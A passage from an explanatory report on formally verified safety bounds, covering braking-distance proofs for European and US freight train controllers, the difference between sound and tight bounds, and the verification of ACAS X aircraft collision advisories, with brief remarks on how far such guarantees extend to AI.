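# Verified Safety Bounds in Physics-Based Engineering, and How Far They Extend to AI

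## What makes a safety bound verified, and what makes it useful

A verified safety bound is a limit on a system's behavior, backed by a mathematical proof that the system stays within it in every case that a model of the system allows. Engineers have derived such bounds for trains, aircraft, chemical reactors and power grids. They can do this because they know the physical equations for how these systems move, heat up or lose synchronization, and can measure the quantities in those equations, such as mass, braking force and reaction rate. A model built on physical laws and measured parameters, and not only on a fit to past data, is called a first-principles model.

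The work belongs to formal verification, a field between mathematics and computer science in which researchers try to prove that a property holds in every case, including those that tests miss. Speeds, gradients and loads vary continuously, so no railway can test every combination of them. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (Kabra, 2023) explains to readers outside the field that one proof can cover what would otherwise take infinitely many simulations. Power engineers have the same problem. According to *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026), they simulate a handful of emergencies and check whether frequency and voltage stay within limits, which leaves the cases in between unexamined.

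A proof shows only that a bound is true, and a true bound can still be far too conservative to use in running a railway.

### A model, a specification and a proof

Take a train moving at speed v on level track, with brakes that slow it at a constant rate b. It comes to rest after a time v/b. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers a distance of

v²/2b

before it stops. At 40 m/s (144 km/h) and with b = 1 m/s², that is 800 m.

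Any formal guarantee about this train has three parts. The model consists of the equations of motion and the value of b. The safety specification is a precise statement of the states the train must never enter: here, any position beyond the point m where its permission to travel ends. The proof shows that a train obeying the model satisfies the specification. The statement that the proof has to establish joins the model to the specification, and it fits on one line in an example from *Case Study: Verified Train Control Systems*, a web page on proofs that the computer scientist André Platzer and his colleagues carried out for European and American railways:

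v² ≤ 2b(m − z) → [train] z ≤ m

The letter z is the train's position. The word in brackets stands for the model, meaning everything the train and its controller can do. The specification is z ≤ m. The condition before the arrow requires the remaining track, m − z, to be at least v²/2b at the start.

For a braking train, the proof is short. The left side, v², shrinks at the rate 2bv because the speed drops at the rate b, and the right side shrinks at the same rate because the train uses up track at speed v. The inequality therefore keeps holding if it holds at the start. Since v² cannot be negative, neither can m − z, so the train never passes m. This argument covers every speed and starting point that satisfies the inequality. A working controller also decides when to brake, which makes the train a hybrid system, one that combines continuous motion with discrete control decisions. The full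 proof must also show that the controller never waits to brake until the condition has failed.

The guarantee holds for the model, and it holds for the real train only to the extent that the model fits it. A downhill slope of 0.5% reduces the braking rate by about 0.05 m/s², so the train needs roughly 840 m to stop. The 800 m bound is therefore wrong on that hill, even though the proof contains no mistake. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer verified a freight-train controller in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* (2022). They warn that leaving out the slope of the track, or the gradual build-up of pressure in air brakes, can make an otherwise verified controller unsafe.

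Some proposals for AI safety adopt the same structure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with a world model (a formal description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof or some other quantitative guarantee. The paper cites physical engineering as a precedent. Aircraft and nuclear power plants must already pass rigorous certification, and bridges became far safer as theory improved. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade. How useful this precedent is for AI depends in part on how good the bounds in engineering are.

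### Soundness

Nobody knows a train's braking rate, b, exactly, since rain, wear and load all change it. Suppose the engineers can show only that b lies between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s². The train then needs between 727 m and 889 m to stop, and the controller has to allow for 889 m. The proof still holds if the formula uses b = 0.9, because stronger brakes make v² shrink faster than the proof requires, which satisfies the inequality with a margin.

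The range from 727 m to 889 m is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything the system can do and possibly more. Verification tools usually over-approximate the reachable set, which is all the states a system can reach from given starting states under the disturbances the model allows. Computing that set exactly is often impossible, so the tools compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set contains no forbidden states, the system can't reach any.

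Errors in such an analysis can go only one way. The larger set may contain a bad state that the real system never reaches, and then the analysis wrongly reports danger, as Moggi, Farjudian and colleagues (2017), in *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, point out. It cannot wrongly report safety. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove the corresponding statement for simplified models with finitely many states: the simplified model cannot pass the check while the system it stands for violates the specification. (Their "system" is still a set of equations. The step from the equations to the physical machine is not part of the theorem.)

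Soundness is easy to lose. Peper and colleagues list common beginner mistakes, including failing to cover all the states, leaving out moves the system can make, and deleting odd-looking behaviour without proving that the deletion is harmless. Moggi and colleagues found a subtler problem in the standard definition of "reachable", which includes only states a system reaches in finitely many steps. A bouncing ball that loses speed at every bounce comes to rest after infinitely many bounces in a finite time, so the standard definition excludes the resting ball and anything that happens afterwards.

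Software adds its own errors. When the equations have no convenient exact solution, many tools guess an approximate one, attach an error margin, and check whether the true solution stays within that margin. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) gives a small example in which a quantity x starts between 1 and 1.25 and grows at the rate x² for an eighth of a time unit. The paper approximates the solution with a simple polynomial and guesses a margin of ±0.125. Substituting the guess into the equation gives an error between −0.047 and +0.082. Because that range lies inside the margin, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution does too. This equation does have an exact solution, which differs from the polynomial by at most about 0.036, so the margin is sound but more than three times as wide as it needs to be.

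Tools that do this at scale use rounded arithmetic and code tuned for speed. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) note that rounding alone can undermine the result, and that nobody had formally verified any tool in one of the most scalable families. In both their paper and Qian and Platzer's, a fast, untrusted program computes the result, and a proof checker then confirms it by logical rules. This precaution is justified, since Qian and Platzer found soundness bugs in two existing implementations.

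### Tight and vacuous

Suppose the engineers can rule out so little about the brakes that b might be as low as 0.1 m/s². The same formula then gives a safe distance of 8,000 m. This bound is as sound as the other two, but a train with ordinary brakes could have stopped in 800 m. Trains at full speed would have to run 200 seconds apart, instead of the 22 seconds that 889 m would allow. A train approaching a stop signal would have to start slowing 8 km away and take more than six minutes to make a stop that needs only 40 seconds. That might be acceptable on a quiet rural line, but it would not be on a busy commuter line.

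A tight bound is close to the system's true limit, so staying within it reduces performance only slightly. A vacuous bound is true but so loose that it rules out nothing of interest or forbids all useful action. The train's bound becomes vacuous as the assumed b approaches zero, because the safe distance grows without limit and only a train that never moves satisfies the bound. A parked train meets the specification z ≤ m, so the proof still holds and does not show that the bound has become vacuous.

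The word "vacuous" comes up often in machine learning theory, where researchers try to bound how many mistakes a trained network will make on new data. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a network will misclassify fewer than 500% of new images, which is correct but true of any network. Such a bound is informative only below 100%, and one classical family of bounds needs about as many training examples as the network has parameters to get there. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) showed that a different method could give bounds below 100% for networks with millions of parameters and much less data.

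Verification engineers also call a conditional requirement "vacuous" when its condition never occurs. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) discusses a rule that every request must be acknowledged within a set time. A system that never receives a request satisfies the rule without doing anything. In this report, "vacuous" always refers to looseness.

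A bound can be loose because of what the engineers do not know or because of how they did the mathematics, and the remedies differ. If b really may be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, then 889 m is the smallest sound distance, and only better knowledge of the brakes can shorten it. The mathematics can make a bound looser still. Peper and colleagues divide a vehicle's possible states into a grid of cells and treat all the states in a cell alike, so the simplified model allows moves that the real vehicle cannot make. On the railway, a method that puts all speeds from 35 to 40 m/s into one cell has to assume 40 m/s for all of them. A train at 36 m/s, which needs at most 720 m, must then keep 889 m clear. A finer grid would recover most of the difference but would take more computing.

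The same trade-off would apply to a world model that includes people. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for the model to over-approximate conservatively wherever feasible, and suggest allowing each person a set of possible behaviours. Widening that set would make the guarantee more like the 8,000 m one.

### Measuring how tight a bound is

Engineers in different fields report tightness in different units, but three measures cover most of the evidence. The table illustrates each measure with the train. The train's real braking rate is always 1 m/s², and only the engineers' knowledge of it changes.

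| What the engineers can show about b (m/s²) | Distance the controller must keep at 40 m/s | Distance wasted | Highest speed the bound permits with 800 m of clear track | Share of the true limit (40 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 1 | 800 m | 0 m | 40 m/s | 100% |
| between 0.9 and 1.1 | 889 m | 89 m | 37.9 m/s | 95% |
| at least 0.1 | 8,000 m | 7,200 m | 12.6 m/s | 32% |

Undershoot is the railway engineers' term for the distance wasted when a train stops short of the permitted point, and Kabra and colleagues judge their controllers by it. Some undershoot results from ensuring that the train never overshoots, which would be a safety violation. An operator can compare undershoot directly with a target, which Kabra and colleagues set at a maximum of 1,000 feet (about 305 m).

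A power grid has no stopping point, so the natural quantity is how much load the network can carry before its generators lose step with one another. The measure is the ratio of the certified limit to the limit found in simulation. In *When Gigawatts of Computational Load Disappear*, Chertkov (2026) found that, on a standard 118-node test network, a widely used test certifies loads up to 4.36 times the base level, while a numerical search could follow a stable operating state up to about 5.27 times, giving a ratio of 0.83. Between those two loads the test is inconclusive, and Chertkov stresses that failing it does not prove instability. If the simulations miss a way for the system to fail, however, the simulated limit is too high, and the certified limit is closer to the true one than the ratio suggests.

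The remaining measure is the gap between the proved worst case and the worst case observed. It suits neural networks because nobody can read their behaviour off an equation. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) train networks to choose settings for power plants. They report the largest violation of the grid's operating limits found on sampled inputs, and a proved upper bound on the violation for any input in the permitted range. The true worst case lies between the two figures.

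A small gap therefore means both that the bound is tight and that the samples came close to the worst case. A large gap is harder to interpret. Suppose a railway records a thousand emergency stops from 40 m/s, the longest of them 830 m, and the proved limit is 889 m. The 59 m difference may be slack in the bound, or the thousand stops may not have included a wet day with worn brakes. To find out, someone has to tighten the proof or test the brakes in those conditions.

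## Train control: machine-checked proofs about braking distance

Railways prevent collisions mainly by dividing the track among the trains. Each train holds a movement authority, which is permission to run up to a certain point. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), a signalling standard, a computer called a radio block controller sends these authorities to trains and extends them as the track ahead clears. Under ETCS level 3, the authorities follow the moving trains instead of covering fixed sections of track.

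Trains cannot collide if each stays inside its own movement authority and no two authorities ever overlap. Two colliding trains would be at the same point on the track, and that point would belong to both authorities, so the authorities would have to overlap. Platzer and Quesel built a safety proof for ETCS on this fact in *European Train Control System* (2009).

Because of this argument, the rest of the proof has to deal with only one train and its radio block controller, however many trains the railway has. To test their software, Platzer and Quesel also verified a two-train system directly, which took about 2,280 seconds, compared with 250 for a single train.

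The argument treats trains as points. A real authority has to end behind the tail of the train in front, and the model does not calculate where that tail is. The argument also assumes that authorities never overlap, but some railways allow exceptions. Under US federal rules in the eCFR, a railroad with manual signalling may admit a passenger train to an occupied section at restricted speed "when absolutely necessary". Signalling software keeps authorities apart, and formal methods are well established in that field. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that a system developed with formal methods runs on more than 100 metro lines. The proofs below address the other half of the problem, whether a moving train can stop in time.

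### The European proof

Platzer and Quesel use a slightly more general form of the condition v² ≤ 2b(m − z), in which a train may pass the point m at a permitted speed d:

v² − d² ≤ 2b(m − z)

The proof is written in differential dynamic logic, a language for statements about hybrid systems. A model in this logic looks like a short computer program whose instructions can include differential equations. In the formula [train] z ≤ m, the word in brackets stands for such a program. KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X are theorem provers for this logic. A user or a search program proposes proof steps, and the prover accepts only those that follow from the logic's rules.

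The train proofs rely mainly on two rules. The loop rule covers a controller that runs indefinitely. It requires a condition, called a loop invariant, that is true at the start, remains true after each round of the control loop and implies safety. The differential invariant rule covers motion. It compares how fast two quantities change, as in the earlier argument that v² shrinks as fast as the remaining track allows, so the proof doesn't require solving the equations of motion.

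*Formal Verification of Train Control with Air Pressure Brakes* (Mitsch, Gario and colleagues, 2017) reports that a team including Platzer checked the logic behind the prover, KeYmaera X, in two independent proof assistants, Isabelle and Coq. KeYmaera X still passes the final arithmetic to outside solvers, so the guarantee also relies on them.

A real controller checks its position and speed only at intervals. Between two checks, which may be up to T seconds apart, the train could be accelerating at its maximum rate A. For a train that has to stop at m, Platzer and Quesel prove that the controller must start braking when the remaining distance falls to

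v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)

The first term is the braking distance. The second is the distance covered during the T seconds, plus the extra distance needed to lose the speed gained in that time. For the train at 40 m/s with b = 1 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and a reaction time of T = 1 s, the total is 860 m, which is 60 m more than the braking distance.

Platzer and Quesel also proved that these conditions are sharp, meaning both sufficient and necessary. A train that violates the first condition will overshoot even with full brakes. If a controller uses a smaller distance than the second formula gives, the train will overshoot under some sequence of events that the model allows. A train that was coasting at the last check will still stop a little early, because the controller had to allow for acceleration that did not occur.

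The official ETCS specification does not state these conditions, and the model that Platzer and Quesel first built from it was unsafe. That model did not specify how early a train must brake, and it let the radio block controller command physically impossible stops. Platzer and Quesel found the missing conditions by attempting the proof and seeing what it lacked.

A train that never moves would satisfy the safety statement, so they also proved that a train under the corrected rules can reach any point on the line, as long as the track ahead clears.

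Kabra and colleagues note that this model ignores slopes, curves, resistance and the time air brakes take to build up. Platzer and Quesel account for some of these effects in a version that lets an unknown disturbance, such as wind or friction, change the acceleration by up to u. The formulas stay the same, except that b − u replaces b and A + u replaces A.

An engineer could make this version cover hills by setting u to the pull of the steepest slope on the railway, but the controller would then assume that slope everywhere. If that slope were 3%, the 860 m would grow to about 1,220 m, even on level track. The theorem does not cover brakes that build up gradually, because it requires the train to slow at a rate of at least b − u from the moment braking starts.

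### Air brakes

On a freight train, the locomotive applies the brakes by letting air out of a pipe that runs the length of the train. Each car brakes harder as the pressure in the pipe drops, and the drop takes time to reach the rear cars. Under a US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) formula, the brakes take about 24 seconds to reach full force on a 10-car train and 107 seconds on a 100-car train.

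Mitsch and colleagues verified two controllers for such trains on flat track. One assumes the brakes have no effect until they reach full force, which is safe because it overestimates the stopping distance. The other accounts for the gradual build-up of braking force. The table gives the stopping distances that each controller needs for loaded trains, including safety margins.

| Speed and length | No effect until full force (ft) | Gradual build-up (ft) | Difference (ft) |
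|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph, 10 cars | 597 | 409 | 188 |
| 10 mph, 40 cars | 982 | 565 | 417 |
| 10 mph, 100 cars | 1,814 | 822 | 992 |
| 60 mph, 10 cars | 10,817 | 9,743 | 1,074 |
| 60 mph, 40 cars | 13,123 | 10,859 | 2,264 |
| 60 mph, 100 cars | 18,111 | 13,188 | 4,923 |

The FRA's performance objective allows an undershoot of 500 ft for trains slower than 30 mph and 1,000 ft for faster ones. At 60 mph, the cruder brake model alone causes an undershoot of more than 1,000 ft for all three trains. The finer model took more work to verify. Its proof has about 60,000 steps, compared with 36,000 for the cruder model, and the team had to simplify the arithmetic by hand before the solvers could handle it.

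The prover, KeYmaera X, also found a counterexample to a plausible way of calculating the margin for a fast train that is already slowing down. The calculation used the lower speed the train will have at the next check, but the train needs more room at the higher speeds it passes through before then.

For a variant of the cruder controller, Mitsch and colleagues also proved a limit on undershoot, the distance by which the train stops short of the permitted point. This efficiency bound can be loose too. For the 100-car train at 60 mph, their formula puts it at about 9,400 ft, more than nine times the objective.

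### The American freight model

The 2022 proof by Kabra and colleagues was the first to include all the forces in the FRA's model of a freight train. Each earlier proof had left out at least one of them. The model is Newton's second law:

mass × acceleration = locomotive force − brakes − grade − curvature − resistance

- Grade is the pull of gravity along a slope, and it is negative downhill. It is proportional to the train's weight and to the average slope under the train.
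- Curvature is the extra friction on bends, which is proportional to weight and to the average curvature under the train.
- Brake force starts at an initial value, rises steadily as air pressure changes along the train, and levels off at a maximum.
- Resistance follows the Davis equation, a formula with coefficients from experiments. It has one term for weight, one for the number of axles, one for weight times speed, and one for the square of speed.

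These forces differ greatly in size. For an 11,093-ton train, a 0.5% slope produces a force of about 111,000 pounds, while the Davis term for weight times speed is about 6,700 pounds at 60 mph. Curvature and resistance can only slow the train, so a controller that ignores them is still safe, though it brakes earlier than it needs to. Ignoring a downhill slope is unsafe because the slope pulls the train forward.

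The proof is written before anyone knows which track the train will run on, so Kabra and colleagues treat slope and curvature as arbitrary functions of position, with limits on how large they can be and how quickly they can change. The theorem covers every track within those limits, and a railroad can insert its own figures later without a new proof.

The controller repeats the same steps at least once every T seconds:

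1. It calculates an upper bound on the distance the train would need if it accelerated until the next check and then braked to a stop.
2. If the remaining authority is longer than this bound, the driver or an automatic system may choose any acceleration the train is capable of.
3. Otherwise, it applies full brakes.

In the simplest version, the main part of the loop invariant is that the remaining distance is at least the braking distance, v²/(2(b − s)). Here b is the deceleration available immediately, before the air brakes take effect, and s is the acceleration due to the steepest permitted downhill slope.

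While the train brakes, its braking distance shrinks at least as fast as the remaining track, so the invariant still holds. While it drives freely, the first step has already left enough room for the worst acceleration, so the invariant also holds at the next check. The same argument applies to every round, so the guarantee has no time limit.

Solving the equations of motion exactly would give the tightest bound on stopping distance. Because the Davis equation includes the square of speed, the solution contains tangents and inverse tangents, which are transcendental functions. Arithmetic with such functions is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every statement that involves them. Polynomial arithmetic is decidable, but the solvers can get extremely slow as formulas grow. The team therefore needed a formula for stopping distance that uses only simpler algebra, never falls below the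 true distance, and is short enough for the solvers to handle.

Their first formula assumes the steepest downhill slope everywhere and ignores air brakes, curvature and resistance. It has the same form as Platzer and Quesel's formula with disturbances, with s in place of u. They then improved it by adding one force at a time.

The slope at the train's current position is known, and the slope can change only gradually, which limits the slope the train can meet before the next check. That limit depends on how far the train travels, which depends on its speed, which depends on the slope. To avoid this circularity, Kabra and colleagues first calculate a crude upper limit on speed from the steepest slope, then use it to get a better limit on the slope. Repeating this would improve the limit further, but each repetition lengthens the proof and gains less.

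The improvement applies only to the interval before the next check. The formula still assumes the steepest slope throughout braking. For the 40 m/s train on level track, on a railway whose steepest slope is 3%, the improvement would save about 17 m out of 1,220 m with a one-second interval. With the ten-second interval that many train controllers use, it could save up to about 210 m out of 2,070 m.

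The second improvement includes the air brakes' force as it builds up. The proof has to treat three cases separately: the brakes are already at full force, they reach full force before the train stops, or the train stops before they reach it.

The last improvement replaces the exact effect of resistance with a first-order Taylor polynomial, a straight-line approximation based on the current speed. The approximation is a valid upper bound only while the train has enough power to accelerate, so the controller checks for that and otherwise uses an earlier formula. To prove the bound, Kabra and colleagues introduce a "ghost" train that always has the worst slope and curvature. They show that the real train never goes faster than the ghost, and then bound the ghost's speed.

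### Troughs and crests

The theorem shows that the train never overshoots, but it does not limit how early the train stops. To measure that, Kabra and colleagues simulated a loaded 75-car train at 60 mph in a trough, where the track changes steadily from 0.5% downhill to 0.5% uphill over 7,000 ft. They compared their controller with an enforcement algorithm from a 2009 FRA report. The algorithm predicts the stopping distance by numerical integration, adding up the train's motion over small time steps.

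The errors from the steps do not reliably cancel out. The team tried about 400 end points for the movement authority, spaced 10 ft apart, and the baseline algorithm underestimated the stopping distance for 19 of them. The algorithm adds a safety offset to its prediction to guard against such errors. The table includes results for one of these 19 end points, at 7,910 ft, and for a later test on a crest.

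| Controller | Trough, 0.5% slopes | Crest, 3% slopes (outside the proof) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with safety offset | stops 2,021 ft short | stops 1,539 ft short |
| Baseline without offset | overshoots by 9 ft | overshoots by 14 ft |
| Verified controller | stops 332 ft short | stops 528 ft short |

In the trough, the baseline with its offset starts braking at 3,609 ft and misses the 1,000 ft objective by a wide margin. Without the offset, it passes the end point at about 5 mph. The verified controller starts braking at 5,368 ft and stops about 100 m short of the end point, well within the objective. A monitor that the team derived from the proof raises an alarm about the baseline without its offset at the same position, 5,368 ft.

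Much of that remaining 332 ft probably comes from the slope assumption. The train brakes on the uphill side of the trough, while the formula assumes a 0.5% downhill slope, which the team chose to match the trough. On a railway with steeper slopes elsewhere, the controller would have to assume a steeper descent and would stop the train earlier in this trough.

The comparison somewhat favors the verified controller, because the simulated train had exactly the brakes that the controller assumed. On a real railway, an offset also has to compensate for brakes that are weaker than expected, a need that doesn't arise in this simulation. Still, the simulation supports the team's main point about numerical integration, since the train overshot even though every brake figure was correct.

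The theorem assumes that the locomotives are strong enough to climb the steepest slope and to hold the train still on the steepest descent without air brakes. In the crest test, the team simulated a train too weak to meet this condition on 3% slopes. The verified controller stopped the train 528 ft short, but the theorem does not guarantee that result.

Another simulation shows why the condition matters. A weak 128-car train starts at rest on a 3% descent, a short distance from the end of its authority. It begins to roll and passes that point before the air brakes build up enough force to stop it. No controller could have prevented this by braking earlier, because the train was never in a safe state.

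### Finding the proofs automatically

Proofs like these used to need an expert in the logic. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 instead. GPT-5 proposes a proof and KeYmaera X tries it. If the attempt fails, GPT-5 summarizes what went wrong and tries again. Because KeYmaera X checks every step, a mistake by GPT-5 can waste time but cannot produce a false theorem. The system proved all five test problems, while KeYmaera X's existing automation proved none. One of the problems, a cooling system for a nuclear plant, had taken an expert three days.

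One of the five was a train with Davis resistance and air brakes, but no slopes or curves. GPT-5 found a proof in about 44 minutes, for $7 in model fees. The theorem is weaker than the one from 2022 because it states only that the train's controller has some way to stay safe, which a controller that brakes constantly would satisfy. In a separate task, the system worked out which control choices are safe. For the train, the team told it to look for a solution that ignores how resistance and air brakes help slow the train, so the result loses the efficiency gained by the 2022 refinements.

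*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of finding the least restrictive safe controller. It treats control as a game between the controller and its environment, and proves that a most permissive winning policy always exists, one that rules out no choice unnecessarily. The paper's practical algorithm may produce a more cautious policy, because the train has to check its options quickly.

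Machine-checked proofs also need upkeep. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) reports that older proofs about a vehicle model had to be redone from scratch because newer versions of KeYmaera X had dropped some of the commands those proofs used.

### Whether the brake figures are right

The 2022 theorem covers every speed, every track profile within its limits and every moment at which the controller might act. The proof does not check the brake force, the brake build-up time or the resistance coefficients, which a railroad has to supply. Kabra and colleagues took their values from test runs and published standards.

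These figures vary widely between the published studies. In the 2022 trough simulation, a loaded 75-car train stops from 60 mph in about 2,200 ft. The 2017 table gives 10,859 ft for a loaded 40-car train at the same speed. The uphill slope shortened the 2022 stop a little, but most of the difference must come from the assumed brakes. Each controller is provably safe for its own study's figures, but a train with the 2017 brakes and a controller using the 2022 figures would overshoot by more than a mile.

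Smaller errors matter too. By proportion, the 332 ft margin in the trough would cover brakes about 13% weaker than assumed. The FRA's safety target allows for such variation: trains should stop in time with a probability of 99.9995%. A proof can guarantee that a train stops in time only if the true brake force never falls below the assumed minimum.

Other inputs also need separate checks. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes software that compares the data installed along European tracks with the official rules. The paper states that it proves nothing about the protocol or the motion of trains. The 2022 proof treats numbers as exact, while real controllers round them. It also assumes a working controller, but according to the US Department of Transportation, a server outage on December 5, 2025 briefly disabled train protection on two Florida railroads.

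One option is to measure the brakes while the train is running. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider a train whose response is an unknown straight-line function of the commanded acceleration. The controller starts with cautious limits on that function and tightens them as it collects noisy measurements. In the earlier example, if measurements raised the guaranteed braking rate from 0.9 to 0.95 m/s², the required distance at 40 m/s would fall from 889 m to 842 m. A second version does the same for a track whose slope is unknown.

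The proof is done in advance, for all possible values of the limits. Only these values change during the journey, and Feng and colleagues require that new information never turn a state that counted as safe into an unsafe one. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee now holds only with a certain probability. It also depends on knowing how large the noise is and on the brakes continuing to behave as they did when the train measured them.

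## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs compared with an operational design

The researchers who proved those train controllers safe had also designed them, so they could choose rules that suited a proof. The developers of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, instead aimed to prevent collisions without bothering pilots more than necessary. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which leads the project, funded a team including Platzer that worked out where the system's advice is provably safe and then checked what the system actually advises.

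ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS, which large passenger aircraft already carry. Both are a last resort when pilots and air traffic controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. In 2026 the US accident investigator, the NTSB, recommended requiring ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. A bill outlined by the House Armed Services Committee would first have a committee consider the requirement and its deadlines.

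A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The safety specification therefore requires that the other aircraft (the "intruder") never enter a flat cylinder, 1,000 ft across and 200 ft high, around the aircraft that carries ACAS X (the "ownship"). The researchers call this cylinder a puck.

### A table of scores

The version of ACAS X for airliners advises only on climbing and descending. Its 16 advisories for encounters with one intruder range from mild ones, such as "do not climb", to "climb at 2,500 ft/min or more". It can also indicate that the pilot need not act.

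The advice comes from a large table that the developers computed in advance. They modeled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. They assigned a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and a small one to an advisory. Dynamic programming, an optimization method, then gives every advisory a score in every state, equal to its expected result over all possible futures. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest entries and picks the advisory with the best score, after some adjustments for factors such as proximity to the ground. Because every alert carries a penalty, waiting sometimes scores best.

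The table defines 29,212,664 interpolation regions in five dimensions, which is too many for the methods used to verify the trains. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore left the table out of the proof. They used the equations of flight to derive a formula for each advisory's safe region. If the intruder is inside that region, a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near mid-air collision. They could then check whether the table ever gives an advisory when the intruder is outside that advisory's region. Because the formulas do not depend on the table, the same proof also applies to later versions of ACAS X.

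### Where an advisory is safe

Suppose two aircraft are flying level, head-on and at the same altitude, and the ownship's pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upward at g/4 or more until the aircraft reaches that rate, which takes at most 3.1 seconds. After that, the aircraft's total height gain is at least 25t − 39 feet, where t is the time in seconds since the climb began, so it is at least 100 ft above the intruder after 5.6 seconds. If the aircraft approach each other at 800 ft/s (474 knots), the advisory is safe as long as they start at least 4,900 ft apart.

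For any advisory to climb, the height gained by the least cooperative pilot is

vt + at²/2 while accelerating, and ut − (u − v)²/2a afterward,

where v is the initial vertical speed, u the advised one and a the minimum acceleration. A pilot who responds more strongly will be higher at every moment. The safe region therefore consists of all intruder positions that stay beside or below the puck as it moves along this lowest path. Advisories to descend work the same way, upside down.

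A proof in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used in the train studies, shows that no near mid-air collision can occur while every advisory stays within its region. The proof covers every compliant pilot response and any number of advisory changes.

The proof uses a definition of the region that refers to every future moment, so evaluating it billions of times is impractical. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also derived formulas for the region's boundary, which consists of parabolas and straight lines traced by the corners and flat bottom of the puck. They used KeYmaera X to verify that both versions describe the same region. Starting with the boundary formulas had made the safety proof much harder.

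Because both aircraft fly straight in the horizontal plane, an encounter on crossing paths is equivalent to a head-on one, with only one adjustment: a narrower puck. For example, if the intruder's path relative to the ownship passes 300 ft to one side, the puck's radius shrinks from 500 ft to √(500² − 300²) = 400 ft.

Pilots also take time to react. The FAA's design assumes that they start to comply within five seconds, or three if the advisory strengthens an earlier one. During the delay, the proof allows any vertical acceleration up to a set limit, even in the wrong direction. With a three-second delay and a limit of g/3, the pilot in the example could be descending at about 1,900 ft/min before starting to climb. It would then take 17 seconds to get 100 ft above the intruder, and the aircraft would have to start 14,100 ft apart. If the pilot flew level for those three seconds, 7,300 ft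 would be enough. Almost half the required distance is therefore needed only in case the pilot accelerates downward during the delay.

Other assumptions make the guarantee weaker than it looks. The model assumes that both aircraft's positions and speeds are known exactly, but real sensors are noisy. It also assumes that the ownship never turns and that there is only one intruder, which flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) defends the straight-line assumption on the grounds that most planes fly straight most of the time. That is less convincing for an encounter between two airliners, because the intruder probably has a collision avoidance system too, and its pilot may be climbing or descending in response. The guarantee also depends on pilots following the advice,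 which they may not do when it conflicts with an air traffic controller's instructions, as it did before the 2002 collision over Überlingen.

### How much of the table passed

In a first check, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined 4,461,600 head-on situations in a development version of the table from July 2014. The advisory failed the safety condition in 44,306 of them, or about 1%. In 11,524 of these cases the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to help, but in the other 32,782 a different advisory would have been provably safe.

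Jeannin and colleagues tested the next version, run 13, far more extensively. They checked all 648,591,384,375 combinations of the table's grid values for seven quantities: the distance between the aircraft, their closing speed, the angle of approach, the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, and the previous advisory. With a three-second pilot delay, they found about 15.2 billion (2.3%) counterexamples, meaning combinations where the table's advisory fails the condition although another advisory would pass it.

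The remaining 97.7% include points where no advisory passes, so not all of them were proved safe. The 2016 paper counts such points separately, but only among the roughly 196 billion points at which no advisory was yet in force. Depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, Jeannin and colleagues found 14.8 to 15.5 billion counterexamples and 10.4 to 13.5 billion points where no advisory passed. The table's choice was provably safe at the other 85 to 87% of the 196 billion points.

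None of these percentages is the chance that a flight will get bad advice. The grid is denser where the developers expected danger: altitude steps are 50 ft when the aircraft are at similar heights and up to 4,000 ft when they are far apart. It also includes very unusual encounters. In one published counterexample, the ownship is climbing at 10,000 ft/min and the aircraft are closing at 2,350 ft/s, or about 1,390 knots. The 2016 paper gives 1,000 knots as the top of the typical range.

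The comparison also covers only the grid points. Most real encounters fall between them, where interpolation can select an advisory that isn't the best one at any surrounding point, so Jeannin and colleagues describe their comparison as a thorough test and not a verification. They proved the theorem about the safe regions for all positions and speeds, but tested whether ACAS X stays within those regions only at the grid points.

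### Advice that causes a collision

In one alarming counterexample, the intruder is 4,000 ft ahead and 600 ft above, descending at 1,500 ft/min, while the ownship is climbing at 1,980 ft/min. The aircraft are closing at 200 ft/s, so they pass each other after 20 seconds. If neither pilot does anything, the ownship passes about 560 ft above the intruder. The table's advisory is not to climb. If the ownship's pilot follows it by levelling off at g/4, the aircraft gains another 68 ft and passes about 32 ft below the intruder.

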